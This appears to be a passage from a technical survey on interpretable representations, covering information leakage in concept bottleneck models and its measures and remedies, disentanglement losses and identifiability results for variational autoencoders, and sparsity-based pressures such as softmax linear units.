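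Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, observed a unit carrying more than its concept in a small trained model. The label was positive if either of two concepts was present. With λ = 1, the values of the first concept's unit already varied with the second concept and the label, although concept accuracy was essentially the same as in a model with binary units. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of the unit's values looked more like the label's than its own concept's.

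### What irrelevant and missing concepts reveal

If a unit held only its concept, a model with a single concept unit should do about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used, with each of the ten concepts in turn. The table shows the typical error in the predicted arthritis grade.

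| Source of the concept values | One concept (range over ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model with one concept unit predicted the grade nearly as well as a model with ten, and much better than a predictor given the concept's true value. The unit must therefore have carried other information about the grade. The sequential and independent models mostly performed about as well as the true-value predictor, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice.

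But a unit can carry information beyond its concept even if it is trained without the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), a network learned two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", from images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so every concept label was "no". A second network then used the two outputs to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69 percent of the time, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed only 50 percent.

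A concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and different digits lie at different distances. The "four" unit's output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone could be used to classify 86 percent of the digits correctly as odd or even. So the concept loss can accidentally leave useful variation in a unit's value, and a later layer can learn to use it.

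Missing concepts make the problem worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive if at least two were present, but gave the bottleneck only two of the concepts. The true values of those two allow at most 75 percent accuracy, because the label depends on the third whenever they differ. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 percent. Each of its two units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit that encoded only its own concept would score 0.5.

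### Where in the image the units respond

A wing-colour unit should depend on the wing. Researchers check this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and that the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar mismatches, and also that concepts with similar predicted values often shared a map. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), all the concepts had very similar maps when every chest X-ray in a class had the same concept labels.

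The labels may explain much of this, since all birds of the same species had the same labels. The independently trained models had the same fault, so the task loss can't be the only cause. Margeloiu and colleagues also warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

### Corrections and weights that mislead

Suppose a person in the stop-sign example confirms that a ball is red and changes the unit's value from 0.91 to 1. The score rises from −3 to 6, and the model assigns a 99.8 percent probability to the ball being a stop sign. The correction was accurate, but it overwrote the information that the output layer was using.

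Parisini and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They trained two models on computer-generated pictures of 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted all the concepts and final labels correctly. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second fell to 67 percentage points below the accuracy of an output layer trained on the true concepts. In similar pairs on two other datasets, the leakier model lost 30 and 14 points. These differences barely showed in ordinary accuracy scores.

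Leakage also makes the output weights hard to interpret. The weight of 100 on "red" makes redness look like strong evidence for a stop sign, although in this data it is no evidence. In the three-concept experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, one concept appeared to matter more than it did. For birds, Margeloiu and colleagues compared each concept's importance in sequentially and jointly trained models with its importance in a model that used the true labels. The match (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training.

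### Measures of leakage

A bad response to corrections shows that a bottleneck leaks, but a good response doesn't show that it is free of leakage. Parisini and colleagues therefore proposed a direct measure based on mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Their concepts-task leakage score for unit i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

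Here ĉᵢ is the unit's value, cᵢ the true concept, y the label and H(y) the uncertainty about the label. In the stop-sign example, the true concept gives no information about the label and the unit's value determines it, so the score is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures whether pairs of units share more information than the true concepts do.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what all the units together add once the true concepts are known:

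I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This measure can detect a case that the CTL score misses. If a unit loses some information about its own concept and gains the same amount of other information about the label, the subtraction in CTL gives zero. The drawback is that estimating the two uncertainties requires training two classifiers. In tests on synthetic data, the estimates usually fell when Makonnen and colleagues reduced the leakage, but their size and stability depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which the true quantity cannot be.

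Debole and colleagues train simple classifiers to predict the label from growing sets of concepts, starting with those least related to it. Their score, LEAK, averages how much better the classifiers do with the units' values than with the true concepts. They also used an older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), which compares how well each unit predicts the other concepts with how well the true concepts predict one another. For both, lower is better. The two disagreed on birds:

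| Bottleneck | Shapes: LEAK / OIS | Birds: LEAK / OIS |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.09 |
| Trained on CLIP's scores | 0.64 / 0.15 | 0.01 / 0.16 |

For shapes, the model trained on human labels scores better on both measures. For birds, the model trained on CLIP's scores does better on LEAK, but its units predicted their concepts far less accurately. A unit that carries little information about anything has little to leak, so a low LEAK score is meaningful only if the unit also passes the detection test.

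OIS has problems too. Parisini and colleagues found that it was well above zero for models with binary units and independent training, which by the researchers' definition cannot leak. It also varied a lot when they repeated the calculation on the same model. Across eight datasets and variants, its correlation with the accuracy lost through corrections ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL.

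All these measures assume the concept labels are correct. But *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists noisy labels as a problem in six of the ten most widely used datasets for concept bottlenecks. If a label is wrong and the unit is right, the measures can count the unit's extra information as leakage.

### A penalty on everything else

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), the diagnosis is that the usual training objective lacks a condition. Training unit zⱼ to predict concept cⱼ increases I(zⱼ; cⱼ), the information the unit carries about the concept. It sets no limit on what else the unit carries. In the extreme case, zⱼ could encode the entire input x and still meet the objective. A unit is limited to its concept only if

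I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0

In other words, once the concept's value is known, the unit reveals nothing more about the input. The proposed minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for departing from this condition. Written as a loss, its objective is

L = L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C,ⱼ + γ Σⱼ D_KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

L_Y and L_C,ⱼ are the task and concept losses, and β and γ set the weights of the second and third terms. D_KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The distribution p describes the unit's value for a given input, and q describes the value predicted from the concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, p is a bell curve of variance 1 around the network's output fⱼ(x), and q is a bell curve of variance 1 around a fixed target tⱼ, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The penalty then reduces to

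D_KL = ½ (fⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

In the stop-sign example, the raw scores behind 0.97 and 0.91 are 3.48 and 2.31. The penalty pulls both towards 3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit. The network can't make up for a smaller gap between the scores by enlarging the output weight, because that would amplify the noise too. The fixed targets also give a person a definite value to enter when correcting a concept.

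Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty by leaving some known factors off the concept list. They then measured what percentage of the uncertainty about those factors the units removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. The table gives that percentage, followed by task accuracy.

| Model | 3D shapes | Small photographs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
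| Concept bottleneck | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| A vector for each concept | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| Binary concepts, predicted in sequence | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On the 3D shapes, the strong penalty removed all the measured leakage, and accuracy fell from 100 to 30 percent. Most of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy had therefore come from information outside its concepts. The leakage measure tracked the colours of the floor and wall, but the task was to name the shape. So a model could score only 2.5 percent, as in the row for the weak penalty, and still pass on all the information it needed for the task.

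The penalty did much less on photographs. On small photographs it reduced the measured leakage by about a percentage point. On birds, leakage fell from 3.8 to 2.4 percent, which is within the spread between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied data. The strong penalty had little effect on concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3 to 95.8 percent on birds.

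The orientation of the 3D shapes was irrelevant to the task, but the ordinary bottleneck's units still removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about it. The minimal bottleneck's units removed none, even with the weak penalty. As with the fours and fives, units can carry extra information that the task never rewarded. Correcting concepts worked best with a weak or medium penalty. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error.

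OIS did better here than in the tests by Parisini and colleagues. It ranked the models in much the same order as the measure in the table, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90. This may be because these models differed more in design than the ones Parisini and colleagues compared.

### Binary units, stronger supervision and independent training

Rounding each unit to 0 or 1 before the output layer removes small differences, such as between 0.91 and 0.97, that can carry information beyond the concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test on data whose concepts had no bearing on the label. Accuracy was high with unrounded units and near 50 percent with rounded ones. When a model averages several predictions to estimate its uncertainty, it has to round each one before averaging, because an average of unrounded values still leaks this extra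 information.

How much performance a model loses with binary concepts depends on how much information the concepts give about the task. In the table above, the model with binary concepts lost 2 points on birds, 5 on small photographs and 70 on 3D shapes. Its internal values still carried as much extra information as before, because rounding only stops the output layer from using it. Rounding therefore doesn't help a person who monitors the raw score.

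Binary concepts can also be meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues created arbitrary yes-or-no concepts by dividing digit images at random. The true values of 100 such concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78 percent accuracy, and a model's unrounded predictions of those values reached 92 percent. Only the additional 14 points are leakage, because the true values alone gave the other 78.

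A larger λ reduces leakage, but no value eliminated it in experiments by Parisini and colleagues. Above a λ of about 10, their models often learned the task badly or leaked more. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using an output layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. For example, a linear layer can't compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present, so training pushes the units to encode the answer.

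Independent training does not push the concept units to encode the label. With all 112 attributes, Koh and colleagues' independently trained model was about 4 points less accurate on birds than their jointly trained one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that an independent model with only 22 attributes reached 47.6 percent accuracy.

### A residual channel for the rest

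A residual channel carries information that the named concepts don't capture to the output by a separate path. This is meant to remove the training pressure to encode it in the concept units. Adding spare units alone doesn't achieve this. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one for the missing third concept, it did not reliably learn that concept, and the two labelled units still predicted that concept with an AUC of nearly 0.7. Concept whitening also left spare axes, but researchers could still predict concepts from axes assigned to other concepts.

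Espinosa Zarlenga added a training term that computes the task loss after setting every concept unit to its true label:

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x) with concepts set to c), y)

The output layer then has to work with true concept values, and only the residual channel can supply the information they lack. With 22 concept units, 500 unlabelled units and a weight of 5 on this term, the model reached 73.3 percent accuracy on birds, almost 26 points more than the independent model, with nearly the same concept accuracy. Correcting concepts raised its accuracy further, whereas corrections had almost no effect without the new term. The term also aligned units that had no concept loss. In an otherwise ordinary network, training repeatedly replaced some units' values with labels, and those units came to predict their labels with a mean AUC of 0.81.

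Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign, and argues that some of it is necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. A model without leakage can't fully explain the task either, so it is less accurate without giving a better explanation. Parisini and colleagues conclude instead that, for high-risk uses, a task may not suit a concept-based model if its concept list can't be completed.

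Espinosa Zarlenga argued that the model still relied on its concepts by comparing its five largest output weights for each bird species with those of the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independent models trained from different random starts. But 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and the gain of almost 26 points presumably came through the small weights.

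The residual channel may also store a second copy of the named concepts. The "red" unit could then be pure and respond correctly to corrections, but setting it to zero would not remove all the information about red from the network. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to favour the simpler solution, in which each concept stays in its own unit, but L_int does not penalise the second copy.

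## Losses that separate factors of variation

Every method so far needs someone to name the concepts and supply examples. Another family of methods looks for concepts in unlabelled data. It assumes that a few factors of variation, such as an object's position, size and colour, combine to produce each image, and it trains a layer so that each unit varies with one factor. Researchers call such a layer disentangled. *Representation Learning* (2012) gave two reasons why a model might be able to find the factors without labels: factors tend to change independently of each other, and only a few change from one moment to the next. The best-known losses rely on the factors being independent.

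### The variational autoencoder

Most of these losses modify the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder, the part that compresses the image, outputs two numbers for each unit j of the narrow layer, a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ². The network draws the unit's value at random from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image x from the drawn values z. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained such networks with the loss

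L = −E[log p(x | z)] + β D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is high when the decoder considers the original image improbable given z. The second compares q(z | x), the bell curves for this image, with p(z), a fixed target in which every unit independently has mean 0 and variance 1. For bell curves this distance equals

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

A unit that always has mean 0 and variance 1 adds no penalty to the loss and carries no information. A unit with mean 1.5 and variance 0.05 adds a penalty of about 2.1, or 8.6 if β is 4, so the model will use it only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that.

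Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues expected a higher β to push the network towards the most efficient code, which they thought would keep independent factors apart. On photographs of faces, with β at 250, changing a single unit changed the angle of the head, the emotion or the hair style. The ordinary VAE mixed the angle with emotion, glasses and gender. However, a higher β can blur the reconstructions, because fine detail no longer fits through the layer. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) proposes loosening the limit during training to recover some of the lost quality.

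### Penalising dependence between units

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, showed that the β term penalises three things at once. Averaged over the data set, it equals

I(x; z) + D_KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ D_KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

where q(z) is the distribution of the units' values over all images.

- I(x; z) is the information the units carry about the image. Penalising it harms reconstruction.
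- The middle term is the total correlation. It compares the units' joint distribution with what it would be if they were independent, and it is zero only if they are.
- The last sum keeps each unit's own distribution close to the standard bell curve.

For example, two binary units that always agree and are each on half the time have a total correlation of 1 bit. Chen, Li and colleagues attributed the β-VAE's success to its penalty on total correlation, so their method, β-TCVAE, multiplies only that term by β. On simulated shapes and faces, it separated the factors better than the β-VAE while modelling the data equally well. Removing the penalty on I(x; z) made no significant difference, which supports their explanation.

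Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, added the same penalty but estimated it with a second network. They shuffled each unit's values across a batch of images, which breaks any dependence between units, and trained a classifier to tell real combinations of values from shuffled ones. If D(z) is the classifier's estimated probability that z is real, the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real combinations approximates the total correlation. Kim and Mnih warn that a low value is not enough, because units that ignore the image are also independent.

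Scoring these models requires data whose true factors are known, which usually means simulated images. In Higgins and colleagues' test, a classifier predicts from the units' values which factor stayed fixed across pairs of images. Kim and Mnih found a model that scored 100 percent on this test without encoding the shapes' orientation. Chen, Li and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap instead. For each factor, it takes the two units that carry the most information about it, subtracts the lower amount from the higher, and divides by the uncertainty about the factor. Rotating the units spreads each factor over several of them and shrinks the gap. But if one unit combined two factors, both factors could still have large gaps, so the score tests completeness more than purity.

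### Why these models favour the axes

None of this explains why factors should line up with units. Rotation doesn't change the target p(z), or the total correlation penalty when the units' values follow p(z). *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced the alignment to a computational shortcut called a diagonal posterior, in which the encoder outputs a variance for each unit but no covariances. The encoder can therefore add more noise along one axis than another, but it cannot stretch the noise along a diagonal.

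In their example, units x and y produce the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x with variance σx² adds 50σx² to the expected squared error, because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50, and noise in y adds 3σy². For units in active use, the D_KL term in effect fixes the product of the two variances, so reducing the noise in one unit increases it in the other. If the product is 1, noise adds at least 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5 to the error, and the model reaches this minimum by making x precise and y noisy.

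After a 45-degree rotation, noise in the two new units adds 30.5 and 22.5 times its variance to the error. The units matter almost equally, so favouring one helps less, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4. The best rotation makes the two units change the output in perpendicular directions, which lowers this error to 23.2. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, chooses axes in a similar way. If the encoder could also set covariances, it could tilt the noise to match any rotation, and the lowest possible error would be the same for every rotation.

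Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a dataset of synthetic images of flat shapes. The table gives a version of the mutual information gap, where 1 is best. It also gives a measure of how far the decoder's natural axes are from the units' axes, where 0 is a perfect match and a random decoder scored 1.86.

| Model | Separation of factors | Distance from the axes |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
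| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with covariances | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |

Allowing covariances in the posterior removed most of the benefit. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) treats the diagonal posterior as a limitation because it prevents the encoder from expressing dependence between units, but this restriction is useful for anyone who wants aligned units.

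The directions the model tends to learn depend on how strongly each one changes the image, not on whether a person could name it. If two factors change the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, rotating them does not increase the loss. Moving a disc sideways changes as many pixels as moving it upwards, so this mechanism does little to make the model learn horizontal and vertical position rather than the two diagonals.

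### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method is guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabelled data alone.

Suppose position a and colour b vary independently, each following a standard bell curve, and a renderer turns them into an image. Now define

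a′ = (a − b)/√2 and b′ = (a + b)/√2

Each new variable has variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because a and b follow bell curves, a′ and b′ are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A second renderer could take a′ and b′, undo the rotation and then proceed as the first one does, producing the same images equally often. A method given only images must return the same result in both cases, so if it recovers a and b when they are the true factors, it fails when the true factors are a′ and b′.

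This might look like a quirk of bell curves, which have no preferred direction, but the proof covers any independent factors with continuous distributions. It replaces each factor with its percentile, converts the percentile into a value on a standard bell curve, rotates the results, and then reverses the two conversions. For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values 0.84 and 0.5 become 1 and 0 on the bell curve. A 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.76. The new factors are again independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones. Formally, if z has at least two independent components, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and

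∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem does not account for structure in real data. A method can still succeed if its built-in biases, such as the VAE's bias toward perpendicular directions, suit the data, but the theorem rules out relying on this for every data set.

### More than 12,000 models

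Locatello and colleagues then measured how often such preferences suit the data. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven sets of small images. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. Method explained 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the seed, so a model trained with a poor setting and a good seed often beat one trained with a good setting and a bad seed.

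Without labels, a practitioner needs another way to recognise the runs that happened to disentangle well. Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores with four quantities that need no labels, including reconstruction error and total correlation, and found no consistent relationship. They also tried reusing a method and penalty strength that had scored well before. With a new seed, but on the same data set and measured by the same score, this choice did at least as well as a random model 81 percent of the time. The figure fell to 59 percent on a different data set, and to 55 percent when the score was also different.

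The penalties reduced dependence between the randomly drawn values. But people monitoring a unit usually read its mean μⱼ, and the loss did not make the means independent. For most methods, a stronger penalty made them more correlated. Better-separated factors also did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task.

### A few labels

The theorem doesn't apply when labels are available, because they show the factors directly, and a few labels may be enough. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models on four data sets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. One approach was to train many models without labels and use the labelled images only to pick the best. Scores computed from 100 images were often accurate enough for this. The other was to add a loss that trains unit i to predict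 factor i, much as in a concept bottleneck, while still training the whole autoencoder on the unlabelled images.

With 100 labelled images, training on the labels gave better results than using them only to select a model in 70.5 percent of comparisons. The figure was 64.8 percent when the labels were rounded to at most five values, and 67.5 percent when a tenth of them were random. When the labels covered only two of the factors, the two approaches tied. A network trained on the few labels alone did worse than those that also used unlabelled images. These results carry no guarantee, but the added loss determines which unit represents each factor and whether the unit's value rises or falls as the factor increases.

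In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) divide disentanglement into two properties. For example, a unit is consistent with size if the generated object's size never changes while the unit is fixed. It is restricted to size if changing the unit changes nothing else. They proved that labelling a single factor guarantees consistency but not restriction.

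Suppose size and colour are independent and evenly spread, with colour measured around a colour wheel. Unit 1 equals the size, and the decoder sets the colour to unit 1 plus unit 2, wrapping around the wheel. If unit 2 is evenly spread too, the model produces every combination of size and colour as often as it occurs in the real data, and unit 1 always matches the size label. But increasing unit 1 also changes the colour, so the unit passes the detection and purity tests but fails the causal one.

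In practice, Shu and colleagues found that the two properties were strongly correlated across 864 models they trained on simulated 3D scenes, though each model targeted only one property. They suspect this correlation is why earlier researchers believed that labelling one factor was enough to separate it from the rest.

### Pairs, interventions and non-Gaussian factors

Pairs of images that differ in only a few factors can replace labels. This approach uses the second clue from 2012, that little changes from one moment to the next. In the rotation example, suppose position a rises from 0 to 1 between two video frames and colour b stays the same. Only one original factor has changed, but a′ and b′ have both risen by 0.71. If training uses the fact that only one factor changed, it can rule out the rotated version.

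Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that knowing how many factors changed in each pair of images, without knowing which, is enough to separate the factors. The proof assumes unlimited data, independent continuous factors, a smooth and reversible renderer, and enough variety in which factors stay the same. Their practical method doesn't need the number either. For each pair, it measures how much each unit's distribution differs between the two images and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference. Where a unit's difference falls below the threshold, the method replaces the unit's two values with their average, so the model can store only one value for whatever the images seem to share.

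In a study of 15,000 models on five data sets, including photographs of a robot arm, this method clearly outperformed the unsupervised ones. It also made good runs easier to pick, because models with a low reconstruction error on the pairs tended to be the useful ones. The pairs were artificial, though, because the researchers chose them using the known factors.

Pairs can also come from interventions, as when someone moves one joint of a robot arm and photographs it before and after. If only one factor changed and the experimenter knows which, Shu and colleagues' theory guarantees that the matching unit is restricted to that factor. Such pairs for every factor guarantee full disentanglement. But the experimenter has to know every factor that changed. When Locatello and colleagues gave an older method the label for only one of the factors that had changed, its results got worse.

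Another solution is to assume that the factors don't follow bell curves. Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals, relies on this assumption. If two independent factors are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, in which a high value of one unit forces the other close to zero. This dependence between the units makes the rotation detectable. ICA can recover the factors if at most one of them follows a bell curve and the mixing is linear.

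Nonlinear mixing brings the problem back, because the percentile conversion in the impossibility proof can make a rotation undetectable whatever the factors' distributions, so some other limit on the mixing has to replace linearity. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires each factor to change the image in a direction perpendicular to the others, a property that VAEs favour by accident. It shows that, under this requirement, having at most one factor with a bell-curve distribution is again sufficient to separate the factors.

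The table compares the guarantees, assuming that the model fits the data perfectly.

| Added information | Guarantee | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for one factor | Fixing its unit fixes the factor | Whether the unit changes other factors |
| Pairs differing only in one known factor | Changing its unit changes no other factor | Whether other units change the factor |
| Pairs differing in a known number of unknown factors | Each unit follows one factor | Order, direction and scale |
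| Non-Gaussian factors and linear mixing | Each unit follows one factor | Order, sign and scale |
| Labels for every factor | Each unit follows its own factor | Nothing |

The method separates concepts but does not assign them to chosen units. The order of the units is free, so colour might end up in unit 3 in one training run and unit 7 in the next. The sign is also free, so a high value could stand for either end of the scale. Without labels, a person has to inspect the units after training to find out what each one represents.

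### When the factors are correlated

Real concepts often occur together, so a penalty on dependence between units penalizes even units that represent those concepts perfectly. Suppose half the signs in a data set are red, half are eight-sided, and the two properties agree (both present or both absent) in 90 percent of images. Perfect units for "red" and "eight-sided" would have a total correlation of 0.53 bits. The network can avoid the whole penalty by using one unit for "red" and the other for "shape agrees with colour". These two units are independent and preserve all the information, but neither represents the shape. Concept whitening has a similar problem because it tilts the axes of concepts that occur together.

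*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that methods based on independence failed to separate correlated factors on simulated and robot images, although the models could still handle combinations outside the training data. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that even with every label available, no encoder can put correlated factors into independent parts of a layer. It proposes penalising only the dependence that remains once the values of the correlated factors are known. Perfect units for "red" and "eight-sided" would then receive no penalty, but the method needs the factors' values during training.

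Other methods do not require independence. The criterion in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) depends on which combinations of values can occur, not how often. The diamond would fail this criterion because its corners are missing, but the "shape agrees with colour" unit would pass because all four combinations still occur. The definitions of consistency and restriction also work for correlated factors, since they are based on what happens when one part changes and the rest stays fixed.

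*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a loss that rewards units whose values can be recombined into valid images. On simulated 3D scenes, correlating three pairs of factors reduced one disentanglement score from 0.84 to 0.80, a drop smaller than the spread between runs. This is weak evidence because each condition had only three seeds, but the loss at least does not conflict with correlations in the data.

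### Reproducible units and true factors

Two recent papers refine the older penalties. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) breaks the total correlation into smaller parts, and *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) controls how much information passes through the layer separately from how the units share it.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training gives the same result, and structurally identifiable if that result matches the true factors. A network could learn the same units every time without any of them matching a concept. *From Core to Detail* (2026) aims only for statistical identifiability, on the grounds that nobody knows the true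 process behind natural data. It achieves this by requiring perpendicular directions, though the units' order and scale may still vary.

These weaker goals are easier to apply to larger models. The VAE studies by Locatello and colleagues used layers of only ten units, and their scores depended on knowing every factor. The 2026 identifiability theory allows a margin of error and extends to layers before the last one. Under its assumptions, such representations are provably nearly the same from run to run, apart from simple transformations such as rotations. Applying ICA after training can remove much of this remaining freedom, but the resulting directions can be expected to match the true factors only under further assumptions about the data. This post-hoc step leaves the model's own units unchanged.

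## Sparsity as a pressure towards one concept per unit

The losses in the last section reward independence between units. Training can also encourage sparsity, again without labels, by limiting how many units are active on each input or how many of the network's weights are nonzero. Either limit discourages spreading a concept over several units, because doing so uses more of the allowed active units or nonzero weights.

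### Why sparsity favours the axes

A common penalty on activity is the sum of the absolute values of a layer's activations. In the street-object layer from the first section, a red object that isn't round has activations (1, 0) and a penalty of 1. After the 45-degree rotation, its activations are (0.71, 0.71) and its penalty is 1.41. An object that is both red and round has a penalty of 2 before the rotation and 1.41 after it. So aligning the two properties with the axes gives a lower average penalty only if objects with exactly one property are more than about 1.4 times as common as objects with both. When each property occurs independently in 5 percent of objects, those with exactly one are 38 times as common as those with both.

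Sparse activity doesn't rule out mixed units. If one unit responds to both traffic cones and bicycles, and the two never appear in the same image, each image still has only one active unit. Only the main task penalizes this mixing, and only if it requires telling cones from bicycles.

A limit on weights acts on the connections between units instead. Suppose three units in the next layer each depend on whether an object is red. This takes three nonzero weights if redness lies on one axis, but six if it lies on the diagonal between two axes, because each unit then has to read both coordinates. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes activation sparsity, which makes each feature active only occasionally, from weight sparsity, which leaves most features unconnected to most others.

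Neither limit determines which unit represents a concept. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes neither the sum of the activations nor the number of nonzero weights. Any unit could end up representing red, and a concept that a person cares about might not get its own unit.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, built a preference for sparse activity into the activation function of a transformer's MLP layers. The usual function, GeLU, multiplies each unit's input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on x, roughly sigmoid(1.7x). The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a number that depends on the whole layer:

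SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fractions add up to 1, so a larger fraction for one unit leaves less for the others. For the inputs 4, 1, 4 and 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, and the fractions are 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024. Multiplying each input by its fraction gives outputs of about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. The stronger inputs are 4 times as large as the weaker ones, but their outputs are about 80 times as large.

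On its own, SoLU reduced performance to that of an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by following SoLU directly with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. But this step also undoes part of what SoLU does. The table shows the length of the activation vector at each stage for two patterns in a layer of eight units, leaving out the learned scaling that normalisation usually includes.

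| Input | Length before | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on one unit, 0 on the rest | 4 | 3.55 | 2.83 |
| 2 on four units, 0 on the rest | 4 | 0.88 | 2.83 |

SoLU makes the spread-out pattern four times weaker than the single-unit pattern, and normalisation then makes them equally strong again. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this produces two tiers of features: those aligned with a unit, which dominate whenever they are present, and spread-out ones, which have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present.

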